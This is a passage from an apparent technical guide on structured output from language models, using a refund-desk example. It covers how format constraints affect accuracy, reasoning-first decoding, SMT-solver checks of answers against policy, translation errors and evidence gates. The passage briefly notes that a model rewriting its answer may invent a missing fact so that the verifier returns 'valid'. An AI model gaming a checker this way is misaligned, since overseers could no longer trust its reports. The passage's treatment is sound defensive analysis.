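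Researchers have disputed how much this matters since 2024, when Tam and colleagues tested several models with JSON, XML and YAML in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They found that format instructions lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter formats lowered it more. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) later reported mistakes in the 2024 study's prompts. One puzzle had seven answer options, but the prompt told the model to choose from four, and some of the worked examples had nothing to do with the puzzle. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, cites another reply, in which Yuan and colleagues found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. But the prompt mistakes don't fully explain the drop in accuracy, since reasoning outside the format still mostly did better in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

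### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Developers usually ask for JSON in the prompt and also enforce it in the decoder. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of each separately. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered under three conditions: freely; with a prompt asking for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX; and with the same kind of prompt plus constrained decoding. The formats had a place for reasoning before the answer, so a lack of room to reason can't explain the losses in accuracy. Correct answers counted even if they broke the format.

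The tests covered 72 combinations of model, task and format, of which 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect appeared when the prompt merely asked for the format, while the other three showed it only when the decoder enforced the format. Average accuracy was 61.5% for free answers, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it.

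The figure of 36 out of 39 understates the harm from enforcement. It counts combinations regardless of the size of the loss, and with 198 to 500 questions per test, a moderate extra loss can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Enforcement caused 1.6 of the 5.8 points lost. On the mathematics problems, the six models lost an average of 6.6 points when asked for JSON and another 4.3 when it was enforced.

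*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports nearly the opposite. It tested three open models on 200 GSM8K problems, with five runs per condition and the models' separate thinking mode switched off.

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Change from enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | −1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | −4.4 points |
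| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | −25.3 points |

Most of the conflict comes from one model, Llama. Without it, enforcement lowered scores by 1.2 and 4.4 points, about what Lee and colleagues, who tested no Llama model, found for JSON and mathematics. Other evidence also suggests that Llama models of this size perform poorly with enforced JSON. In a table by Nguyen and colleagues that combines their results with those of Tam's team, Llama 3 8B scored 48.9% on GSM8K under constrained decoding and 77.9% when the format applied only after the reasoning. Gemma 2 9B scored 84.2% and 86.9%, respectively.

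The two studies probably disagree about the effect of asking for JSON because they used different tasks. Both tested Qwen3-8B. Asking for JSON raised its score by 4.2 points on GSM8K, which is easy for it, and lowered it by 9.1 points on competition mathematics. Some of the gain may come from scoring rather than better mathematics, because an answer is easier to find in a JSON field than in free text. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, three rules for extracting the answer from the same set of Qwen3-8B outputs gave scores from 54.6% to 90.4%.

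The schema could also differ, but the book doesn't print it. It probably left room for reasoning, because Qwen3-8B would be unlikely to score 93.9% otherwise. Perhaps Llama depends more on line breaks or other tokens that JSON forbids, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Enforcement also caused the largest single loss in *The Format Tax*. GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, lost 2.7 points on mathematics when the prompt asked for XML and 59.4 when the decoder enforced it. Under enforcement, it filled the answer field with statements that it would solve the problem instead of solving it. With enforced JSON it did slightly better than with free text, so Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it for JSON and that the training didn't carry over to XML. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing on average, with or without enforcement, although their services could enforce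 only JSON.

So neither the format request nor the decoder is always the cause. To find out which one matters for a particular model, a developer has to run the same cases three times: without a format, with the format requested in the prompt, and with the format enforced by the decoder.

### Wrong but valid answers from small models

Ray studied models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, and defined the constraint tax as the accuracy lost under a constraint compared with a baseline on the same problems:

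$$\text{Tax}=\max(0,\ \text{Acc}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{constrained}})$$

The formula counts every gain as zero, so it can show only harm. The main test used three models, SmolLM2-1.7B and the versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They solved short problems in arithmetic, logic and object tracking, either with a prompt asking for JSON or with a decoder enforcing a schema that had room only for the answer. SmolLM2-1.7B did better with the schema.

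| Outcome | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | about 0% |

A program reading these outputs would have accepted about as many right answers with the schema enforced as without it, but nearly twice as many wrong ones. Some invalid outputs contained the right answer, and if those are counted, enforcing the schema lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. But most invalid outputs were wrong, and their broken format kept the program from using them. A team that tracks only the share of valid outputs would see an improvement from 61.5% to 100%. Ray recommends also tracking the rate of valid but wrong outputs by checking a sample of valid outputs against known answers.

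The earlier calendar test, in which a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one, isolates the effect better because every output was valid in both conditions. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was prompted for the JSON object, it produced a correct calendar entry for 91.5% of the requests. When the decoder enforced the same object, accuracy was 48.0%, and the duration was the only error in all but two of the wrong entries.

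The concentration of errors in the duration field looks more like a specific fault in how this model, schema and decoding engine worked together than a lack of room to reason or general overload. The request stated the duration, so the model only had to copy it. General overload should have damaged the other fields too, but errors confined to the topic fell from seven to none. Ray doesn't identify the cause, and the test covers a single small model, so the loss of 43.5 points can't be treated as typical of enforcement. The test does show that developers have to check each field separately, because an average over all the fields would have hidden how badly this one was doing.

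### Long schemas, token limits and forced function calls

Fan argues that a format does harm when the model has little spare capacity. The main test used 100 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. A 1,774-character schema required a restatement of the problem, known values, an approach, verified steps and an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% when writing freely but only 52.5% with the schema.

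Most of Haiku's loss came from the 2,048-token limit, which 49% of its JSON answers hit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its score recovered to 84.0%. This also explains why Lee and colleagues, who used short schemas and the higher limit, found no loss for Haiku. Raising the limit barely helped GPT-4o-mini, whose score fell from 62.3% to 34.3% even though none of its answers were truncated. It scored 53.7% with a prose prompt that asked for the same analysis, so longer instructions account for part of its loss and the JSON for most of it.

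Fan then compared several ways of getting structured output from GPT-4o-mini on the same problems:

| Interface | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, without a schema | 51% | 436 |
| Long schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

In function calling, the model returns a function's name and arguments for a program to execute. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a function call, the model returned only the arguments, with no reasoning before them. When the call was optional, the model made it in 8 of 100 cases and scored 57% overall. The larger GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning and made the call in 70 of 100 cases, and also scored 57%, about the same as with free text. The 10% therefore comes mainly from the missing reasoning. None of these tests used a decoder that enforces a schema, so the 10% isn't evidence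 about blocked tokens.

A later result weakens the claim that strong models are safe. When Fan repeated the long-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, far below its original results, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service. That may be right, but a company using the service would still have lost the 30 points. On a harder competition, the stronger Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a difference of seven problems out of 133 that could be chance.

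### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Every remedy lets the model finish its reasoning before the format applies. For the late refund, the output might look like this:

```
The customer bought the item on 27 January and returned it on
28 February. That is 4 + 28 = 32 days, and the limit is 30.
{"days_since_purchase": 32, "opened": null, "opened_quote": null,
 "defects": [], "decision": "deny"}
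```

The program discards everything before the object. The remedies differ in how the system gets from the first part to the second.

The simplest method uses two calls, one to answer in plain text and one to convert that answer to JSON. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and lowered it in two. It also helped with writing, where asking Qwen3-8B for LaTeX lowered its score by 13.7 points in a single call and by 6.1 points when a second call produced the LaTeX. Using two calls takes longer and requires about twice as many tokens.

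Models with a thinking mode can reason freely and then give a formatted answer in one call, because the engine can wait to enforce the schema until the thinking ends. When thinking was on for both the free and the formatted answers, the formats lowered the six open models' scores by at most about three points on any of the three reasoning tasks. Thinking didn't reliably help with writing, and it made 11 of the 72 combinations worse, mostly on logic puzzles.

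Nguyen and colleagues instead let the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, after which the engine enforces the schema. An opening brace can trigger the schema too early, probably because mathematical notation also contains braces. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9% when either a brace or the marker that ends the output could trigger the schema, and 93.4% when only the end marker could. When the model produces the end marker, the engine makes it add the JSON before stopping. This adds 5 to 20 tokens, and all the outputs parsed.

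Hammal and colleagues constrain only the ending. One might try to do this with a single grammar that allows any text followed by an answer in a fixed form. They prove that such a grammar gives the model no guidance. Any token may follow any text, so the set of permitted tokens is always the whole vocabulary:

$$A(x)=V\quad\text{for every text } x$$

The engine can only withhold the end marker until the model happens to write an answer in the right form. In early trials, a model that hadn't used the form on its own kept writing until it reached the length limit. The paper's simplest solution works much like the end-marker trigger. After the model finishes, the program deletes the end marker, and the engine makes the model continue with "The answer is:" and a number.

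A more elaborate version also copes with reasoning that never finishes. While the model writes freely, the program keeps a possible ending in reserve. At each step it calculates a penalty for switching to the ending at that point:

$$\Delta=\max_{v\in V}p(v\mid x)-\max_{v\in S}p(v\mid x)$$

Here $S$ is the set of tokens that can start the ending. The penalty is zero if the model's most likely next token is in $S$. The program keeps one ending in reserve so that it has something to return even if the reasoning reaches the limit. A new ending replaces the reserved one if its penalty is lower or if the reserved one is complete. Returning the ending with the lowest penalty scored only 24.1% on GSM8K with OLMo 2 13B, because it tended to interrupt the reasoning, while returning the last ending scored 87.1%. In both studies, the main danger was switching to the required format too early.

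| Model and test | Free text | Format from the start | Reasoning first | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, GSM8K (Hammal and colleagues) | 84.9% | 16.1% | 87.7% | Constrained ending |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K (Nguyen and colleagues) | 89.9% | 85.7% | 93.4% | End-marker trigger |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MATH (Fan) | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% | Prompt to reason, then write JSON |
| GPT-4o-mini, MATH (Fan) | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% | Prompt to reason, then write JSON |

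*OLMo's format had room only for the answer, while the others had fields for reasoning. Only the first two rows involve constrained decoding.*

The first two remedies appear to beat free text, but the reasoning itself didn't improve. Free-text scoring misses answers that the model states in an unexpected way, and the fixed ending makes them easy to find. Ray also reports that reasoning first and formatting later gave the best results of the interfaces compared on four small models, at 40.7% against 26.8% for an answer-only schema. (The calendar test adds nothing to this, because its "delayed packaging" row just repackages the answers from the prompt-only run.)

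### Errors in the formatting step

A separate formatting step should copy the conclusion unchanged, but it doesn't always. In one GSM8K example from Nguyen and colleagues, the model's reasoning ended with $52,500 but the JSON field contained 52, perhaps because the pattern for the answer didn't allow a comma. In another, the reasoning ended with 0 but the field contained 30. Both conclusions were already wrong, so the copying errors didn't affect the score, but the same kind of error could change a correct answer.

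Their data also indicate how often formatting decides the result. They formatted the same reasoning once with the end-marker trigger and once with a second, larger model, Qwen3-32B. Exactly one of the two methods gave a correct answer in 2.3% of cases for Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, and in 12.5% for SmolLM3-3B on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words. In most of these cases, the trigger gave the correct answer.

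The formatting step sometimes corrects an answer. On the letter puzzle, for example, models often put hyphens between the letters, and a second model may remove them and turn a wrong answer into a right one. This would be a more serious problem in a refund system than in a benchmark, because the formatter would be making decisions, and nobody could tell from the final object whether the first model or the second had approved the refund.

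The formatter also needs clear instructions. When Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a LaTeX grammar without an example, its two-call score on logic puzzles was 36.3 points below its free-text score. With an example, it was 3.3 points above. Both runs started from the same free-text answers, so the drop came from the second call, which may have changed the answers or put them where the scorer couldn't find them.

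For the refund desk, the most dangerous case is when the reasoning concludes that the ticket lacks the needed information, but the formatter's schema allows only "approve" and "deny". The second call therefore needs the same escape values as a direct call. It also needs the original ticket so that it can copy the customer's exact words into `opened_quote`. A simple safeguard is to have the reasoning end with a line such as "Decision: deny" and hold the ticket if that line doesn't match the `decision` field.

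### When a direct schema is adequate

A direct schema works well when the model has little to work out. OLMo 2 13B, which did badly on mathematics when it had to start with the answer, lost only 4.2 points on multiple-choice science questions and gained 0.8 on common-sense ones. Llama-3.1-8B lost 25.3 points on GSM8K under enforced JSON, but when *Inference for Reasoning Models* tested it on simple function calls, enforcing the schema didn't change its accuracy.

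Fan's rule of thumb, that structured output is safe if the model gets more than 90% right without it, is a reasonable starting point, but it fails on the calendar test. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 91.5% when the prompt only asked for JSON, yet lost nearly half its accuracy when the format was enforced, a condition Fan didn't test. The only reliable way to check a small model is to run it with the enforced schema on cases with known answers.

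If a task needs reasoning, a reasoning field at the start of the schema may be enough. With an answer-only schema in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 17.0% on the MATH problems. Adding one short reasoning field raised this to 58.7%, slightly above its free-text score. The field has to come before the answer because a model that writes its decision first can only justify it afterwards. A model that already thinks before it answers may not need the field. Neither kind of reasoning stops a model from filling in facts that the input doesn't contain.

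The refund desk can avoid most of the problem by replacing `days_since_purchase` in the schema with `purchase_date` and `return_date`, so that the model only has to copy two dates and a program can subtract them. A schema without a reasoning field should then be enough for most tickets, and the desk can keep the reasoning field for long complaints in which the customer mentions several purchases.

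## Checking answers against written rules

The refund schema now collects `purchase_date` and `return_date`, and a program subtracts one from the other. It can also test whether the decision fits the facts the model extracted. A few lines of ordinary code are enough for a policy this short. When many rules interact, a developer can write them as logic and use a solver to work out what follows.

### Ranges, dates and agreement between fields

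The simplest checks hardly depend on the policy. *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends "sanity rules", such as requiring an age between 0 and 150, a start date before the end date, and no negative quantities. At the refund desk, the return can't come before the purchase, neither date can be in the future, and `opened_quote` should be null exactly when `opened` is null. The first of these rules would catch a model that swapped the two dates.

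The policy itself fits into one function:

```
def expected_decision(days, opened):
    if opened is True:
        return "deny"
    if days is not None and days > 30:
        return "deny"
    if days is None or opened is None:
        return "insufficient evidence"
    return "approve"
```

The function looks for missing facts last, so it still refuses a 45-day-old return when `opened` is unknown.

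The function derives the decision from the facts, so the program doesn't need the model's own `decision`. The field is still worth keeping because it can reveal conflicts within an answer. For example, if the model outputs 25 days and an unopened item but gives "insufficient evidence" as the decision, its value for `opened` may be a guess.

This works because the policy has only two conditions and the answer is split into fields. A chatbot that replies to customers in sentences has no `decision` field to compare. Searching its replies with regular expressions doesn't help much. Mazza and Levi note in *SCOPE* (2026) that regular expressions take almost no compute to run but miss anything their patterns don't literally contain. An airline's refund policy is also much longer, with exceptions in several sections, and a programmer would have to foresee every way they can combine.

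### What must follow, may follow or can't be true

An SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes statements about numbers and true/false values. It either finds values that make them all true or proves that no such values exist, although it may run out of time on hard arithmetic. To check an answer, let $M$ be the rules, $P$ the premises, meaning the facts of the case, and $C$ the conclusion. The conclusion must follow if the rules and premises leave no way for it to be false:

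$$M\wedge P\models C\quad\text{exactly when}\quad M\wedge P\wedge\neg C\ \text{has no solution}$$

In SMT-LIB, the standard language for these solvers, the operator comes first, and the whole refund policy is one line:

```
(= refundOwed (and (<= days 30) (not opened)))
```

The original ticket supplies one premise, `(= days 25)`, because it doesn't mention whether the customer opened the item. "Approve" becomes the conclusion `refundOwed`. The program then runs two queries:

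| Statements given to the solver | Result |
|---|---|
| The rule, 25 days, and no refund owed | Solution found: `opened` is true |
| The rule, 25 days, and a refund owed | Solution found: `opened` is false |

"Approve" would be wrong in the first solution and right in the second, so it fits the facts but doesn't follow from them. The same two queries give the same verdict for "deny" because it is the opposite conclusion. When neither decision follows, the right output is "insufficient evidence". The two solutions differ only on `opened`, so that is the fact to find out.

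| Facts | "Approve" | "Deny" | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days, `opened` unknown | may follow | may follow | insufficient evidence |
| 25 days, unopened | must follow | contradicted | approve |
| 25 days, opened | contradicted | must follow | deny |
| 45 days, `opened` unknown | contradicted | must follow | deny |

The short function gives the same four outputs. The solver becomes useful when there are hundreds of rules, because nobody has to program the combinations.

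### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

The main commercial service of this kind is Automated Reasoning checks, which AWS released for general use in August 2025. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues described the method that November in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives detailed results.

It includes an example in which the solver disagreed with two language models. A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting a park in the low season, and a chatbot replies that this isn't enough. With the 40% senior discount, a processing fee and tax, admission costs $35.75, so Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the reply correct. The solver found that the visitor could buy $15 of park credit for $9, which cuts the discount to 25% but brings the total down to $35.34.

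The solver's logic is exact, but that total depends on how one reads the policy, which applies a 10% tax to "the final expense" without defining the phrase. The paper's explanation applies the tax to what the visitor spends, counting the credit at its $9 price. If the tax applied to the full admission fee, the visit would cost $35.94 with credit, and the chatbot would be right.

The service works in four steps:

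1. A language model splits the policy document into passages and turns each one into variables, with descriptions in plain English, and rules in SMT-LIB. The software then merges variables that appear to mean the same thing.
2. People review and test the rules.
3. For each answer, several language models (three in the paper) separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. The solver compares the translations, and by default all three have to agree in meaning.
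4. The solver checks the conclusion against the rules and returns a verdict.

The table gives the verdicts and the responses suggested by AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*.

| Verdict | Meaning | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion must follow | Send the answer |
| Invalid | The conclusion contradicts the rules | Rewrite it, and block it if that fails |
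| Satisfiable | The conclusion may follow | Add the missing conditions or ask the user |
| Impossible | The premises conflict with each other or the rules, or the rules conflict | Ask the user, then check the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | Ask the user to clarify |
| Too complex | The input exceeds the limits | Split it up or return a fallback message |
| No translations | No variable fits the text | Send the answer unchecked or use another filter |

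The service should return "satisfiable" for "approve" on the original ticket. It never blocks anything itself, so the shop's program has to act on the result.

Two details conflict with a fail-closed design. The suggestion in the last row lets an unchecked answer through, which may be fine for small talk but not for a refund. Also, if the developer forgets to tag the text for checking, the request skips the check without an error, and the only sign is that the usage counter `automatedReasoningPolicyUnits` reads 0. A refund program should therefore require both a positive counter and a "valid" verdict. The check takes 5 to 15 seconds per answer on average in the version that An and colleagues describe.

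### What "up to 99%" measures

Amazon has changed the wording of its headline claim. AWS first made the claim in the title of its launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). In February 2026, *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) described it as up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". That June, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) used nearly the same words. AWS doesn't name the test behind the figure in any of the three announcements.

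The closest published result comes from Bayless and colleagues, who report more than 99% "soundness". An and colleagues define this as

$$\text{soundness}=1-\frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

The test cases are based on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about 59 documents, with answers that often hold only under certain conditions. They include 377 correct answers and 186 that the checker shouldn't approve. Most of the 186 were made by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory ones. Each of the 563 cases ran three times, giving 1,689 decisions. The checker wrongly approved an answer in 10 of these, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. It also failed to confirm a correct answer in 962 of 1,131 decisions, or 85%.

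| Method | Soundness | Correct answers confirmed | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 | 7.8% |
| Language model as judge, three verdicts agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 49 | 7.3% |

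A checker that rejected everything would have a soundness of 100%, so soundness means little without the share of correct answers the checker confirms. The service confirmed 14.9% of correct answers, and most readers would take "accuracy at detecting correct responses" to mean this share. Overall, the service classified 42.4% of the cases correctly.

An and colleagues reasonably chose soundness because a company with thousands of daily requests wants to know what share of all requests will end in a wrong approval. A customer who receives an approval wants to know the chance that it is wrong, which was 5.6%. Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking wasn't much worse at 7.3%, and it confirmed nearly four times as many correct answers.

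The 5.6% figure depends on the share of wrong answers in the test, which was a third. If a chatbot gave wrong answers only 5% of the time and the checker's error rates stayed the same, about 0.6% of approvals would be wrong. An and colleagues caution that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make.

### Wrong or incomplete rules

Nobody had reviewed the rules in that test. To measure the effect of review, An and colleagues had people correct the rules for Ryanair's refund policy, which took several person-hours, and ran 62 cases with both versions. With the automatic rules, the checker approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. With the corrected rules, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. However, only about a third of the cases were new to the reviewers, and zero errors in 18 cases is compatible with a true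 error rate of up to 15%.

One fault came from an exception elsewhere in the document. The policy first denies a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then later grants one to passengers whom the airline denied boarding. The automatic translation turned these into two contradictory rules, so the check returned "impossible" for a correct answer about denied boarding and listed the two rules responsible.

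That was a helpful failure, because it pointed to the problem. A missing rule may leave no such trace. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* advises writing most rules in if-then form, and a model might translate the refund policy like this:

```
(=> (and (<= days 30) (not opened)) refundOwed)
```

This rule specifies when the shop owes a refund but not when it doesn't. "Approve" for a 45-day-old return would then be "satisfiable" instead of "invalid", and a program that responds to "satisfiable" by asking the customer for more details would do so needlessly. If the translation instead dropped `(not opened)`, "Approve" for the original ticket would be "valid", with a proof.

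AWS lets reviewers read the rules as English text that its software builds from fixed templates. Since February 2026, they can also see which passage each rule came from. The service generates test scenarios from the rules. No language model translates these scenarios, so a wrong verdict must be due to a fault in the rules. Question-and-answer tests check the translation as well as the rules.

Reading rules carefully isn't a reliable safeguard by itself. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), people reviewed changes to access rules for cloud systems. On the hardest part of the task, their accuracy rose from 39% to 93% when a tool summarized exactly which requests the rules would allow. For a refund desk, a table of sample cases and their verdicts, like the one above, would be the equivalent, and a shop manager could check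 it without reading any logic.

### Wrong translations

AWS describes the solver step as mathematically sound but acknowledges that the translation before it may contain errors. The translation depends heavily on how the variables are described. For example, if a variable is described only as how long an employee has worked, "2 years" may be mistranslated when the rules count months. In An and colleagues' test, requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10. The study doesn't separate how many of the remaining 10 came from mistakes shared by all three translations and how many from errors in the rules.

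*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' accuracy on logic and general-knowledge questions when they answered directly and when they wrote an SMT-LIB program for a solver to run. The abstract reports that the effect of writing programs ranged from a gain of 34.8 percentage points on logical tasks to a loss of 44.5 points on factual ones. The gain was for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on ProofWriter, where the premises are explicit, and the loss was for o3-mini on FOLIO.

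| Model | ProofWriter, direct | ProofWriter, solver | FOLIO, direct | FOLIO, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 40.6% | 75.4% | 90.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.0% | 66.6% | 90.1% | 56.3% |
| o3-mini | 88.9% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 80.6% | 58.0% | 93.3% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94.2% | 49.4% | 92.5% | 52.0% |

The contrast between logical and factual tasks doesn't fit these results well. As An and colleagues point out, FOLIO also tests logical inference. On ProofWriter alone, the effect ranged from a gain of 34.8 points for Flash Lite to a loss of 44.9 for DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek v3 had the largest drop, from 100% to 45.0% on ProntoQA, another reasoning test. So the effect depends on the model as well as the task, and the models that did worst when answering directly gained the most. These are early-2025 models, and newer ones may translate better,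 but a developer should still compare both methods on the actual policy.

Ganguly and colleagues then looked for signs that a translation was wrong. The model's uncertainty about each token was a poor sign. For DeepSeek v3, its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.70 on the four datasets. AUROC is the chance that a wrong translation gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing at random.

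Their alternative is to have the model translate the same question many times, parse every version with the SMT-LIB grammar, and count how often each grammar rule appears. For a placeholder $A$ that the grammar can expand in several ways $\beta$, the variation is

$$H(A)=-\sum_{\beta}p(A\to\beta)\log_2 p(A\to\beta)$$

The entropy of a grammar rule is 0 bits if the model always builds that part of the program the same way, and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two ways. Averaged over the grammar, entropy detected wrong answers on ProofWriter with an AUROC of 0.93 for o3-mini but only 0.54 for Flash Lite. The 0.93 rests on very few errors, since o3-mini got about 94% of the questions right and the analysis used 100 samples. Combining several signals worked better, and withholding the most doubtful answers cut error rates by 14% to 100%.

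Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett test the translation itself in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. They translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a solver to compare the two logical versions. They tried this on two Texas legal codes. Agreement between the versions is evidence of a faithful translation but not proof, because a model can lose the same exception in both directions.

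*FOL-Proof* (2026) replaces the second opinion with a fixed grammatical analysis that derives the possible readings of a sentence. It certifies a translation that is logically equivalent to at least one of these readings, and can abstain if the analysis is inconclusive. If a sentence has two readings, it can therefore certify a translation of the one the writer didn't intend.

*NeuroSTAR* (2026) deals with rules about the order of events, such as "inspect the item before paying". Several models propose formulas for each rule. The system then finds sequences of events on which the formulas disagree and uses them to guide the models toward a common version. Accuracy was 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered test sets, but the researchers had first discarded 48% of the benchmark data as ambiguous or inconsistent. A shop can't discard such rules from its policy, so someone has to decide what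 they mean.

### Claims outside the policy

A verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. Missing vocabulary was the main obstacle in the NeuroSTAR researchers' work on driving law. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the check may mark the claim as valid.

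A refund-desk chatbot might write that the shop owes a refund and will add a $20 voucher. If the policy has no variable for vouchers, the solver checks only the refund. The service lists the voucher as untranslated, and AWS tells developers to look at that list. But AWS's sample code for combining findings ranks "no translations" above "valid" and uses the lowest-ranked finding as the overall result, so an answer with one proved claim and one unchecked claim counts as valid.

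Premises are a bigger problem, because they can come from the answer being checked. An and colleagues translate "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" into a premise about the money and a conclusion about entry. By the same method, "Since you haven't opened the item, we owe you a refund" would become the premise that the item is unopened and the conclusion `refundOwed`. The verdict would be "valid" even if the customer never said whether the item had been opened.

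This matters when a program sends the verdict back to the model for a rewrite. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%, mainly by fixing answers that had left out a condition. Adding "if you haven't opened it" makes a chatbot's reply true and useful. But a refund desk has to decide whether to pay, and a conditional answer doesn't settle that. If the model writes "since you haven't opened it" instead, it has invented the missing fact, and the answer would probably still get a "valid" verdict.

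### Other ways to build and test rule sets

In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) turn each company guideline into a logical formula and each part of the formula into a true/false question about the document. A language model answers the questions, and a solver uses the answers to make the decision. The researchers tested the system by checking five confidentiality agreements against 95 guidelines, which gave 475 decisions that the company's lawyers had verified.

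With GPT-4.1, PolicyGuard was 93.4% accurate, compared with 75.8% when the same model judged each guideline directly. Always answering "compliant" would have scored 86.5%, so the F1 score for finding violations is more informative. PolicyGuard's F1 score was 73.7, while the prompting methods scored at most 42.9. Clearer rules account for part of the gain, since adding the rewritten rule to the prompt raised direct accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%. PolicyGuard's decisions were also more consistent, with 97.0% identical across ten runs.

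To test each rule, the system rewrites a compliant passage so that it breaks the rule, then checks that the whole pipeline detects the violation. If it doesn't, a model repairs the formula or the question. This test finds rules that never flag a violation, but not rules that flag compliant passages. At the refund desk, the true/false questions could also treat an item as unopened when the ticket doesn't mention whether it was opened, unless a second question checked whether the ticket describes it as unopened.

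Mazza and Levi's SCOPE looks for errors in both directions. It compiles a policy into a Python program that asks small models narrow questions and does the counting and arithmetic in code. Other models then write cases on which the program and the policy are likely to disagree. A stronger model labels these cases using the full policy text, and the system revises the program. SCOPE had the highest average accuracy on four policy tasks with 163 to 371 examples each. Mazza and Levi give up formal guarantees so that SCOPE can handle policies that no solver accepts. If the stronger model misreads the policy, the revised program will probably contain the same mistake.

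Rules can also go into the prompt without any check afterwards. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) gave an agent formal accounting rules this way in *VERAFI* and report a gain of 4.3 points on financial questions. The rules guide the agent but don't verify its answers, even though the system's full name includes the word "verified".

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's actions instead of its answers. The rules are written in Lean, a programming language that also supports machine-checked proofs. A model drafted 45 rules from the policies of simulated retail, airline and telecom services, and people corrected them. Before the agent can change an order or issue a refund, the checker tests the proposed action and blocks it if a rule fails or a required fact is missing.

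Agents carried out at least 33 actions that the rules forbid without the checker, and none with it. A separate language model judged whether the agents had broken the original written policy, including parts that the rules leave out. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the checker and 5.6% with it. Some of that 5.6% may be the judge's mistakes, but it is a rough measure of how much of a written policy a perfectly enforced set of rules can miss. With the checker, task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%, or to 70.9% when the agent learned which rule it had broken.

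LeanGuard takes its facts from the service's database and its log of earlier events, so an agent can't satisfy a rule just by stating that the customer has agreed. The refund desk could likewise take both dates from its order records. Those records don't show whether the customer opened the item, so the desk still depends on what the model finds in the ticket for that.

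## Requiring evidence for each claim

Rule checks and solvers take the model's facts as given. An evidence gate tests each reported fact by asking for a passage that supports it. The full procedure has five steps, and only some of them are mechanical:

| Step | Who or what does it | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | The schema, if each fact has its own field; otherwise usually a model | Only with separate fields |
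| Attach a source passage to each claim | The model that wrote the answer | No |
| Check that the passage exists | A text search or a database lookup | Yes |
| Check that the passage supports the claim | A second model call or a person | No |
| Accept or downgrade the claim | A fixed rule | Yes |

The refund schema already covers the first two steps, since each fact has its own field and `opened_quote` asks for the ticket's exact words. (A chatbot's reply is harder to split, because one sentence can promise a refund and a voucher.) The third step takes a few lines of code:

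```
def quote_exists(quote, ticket):
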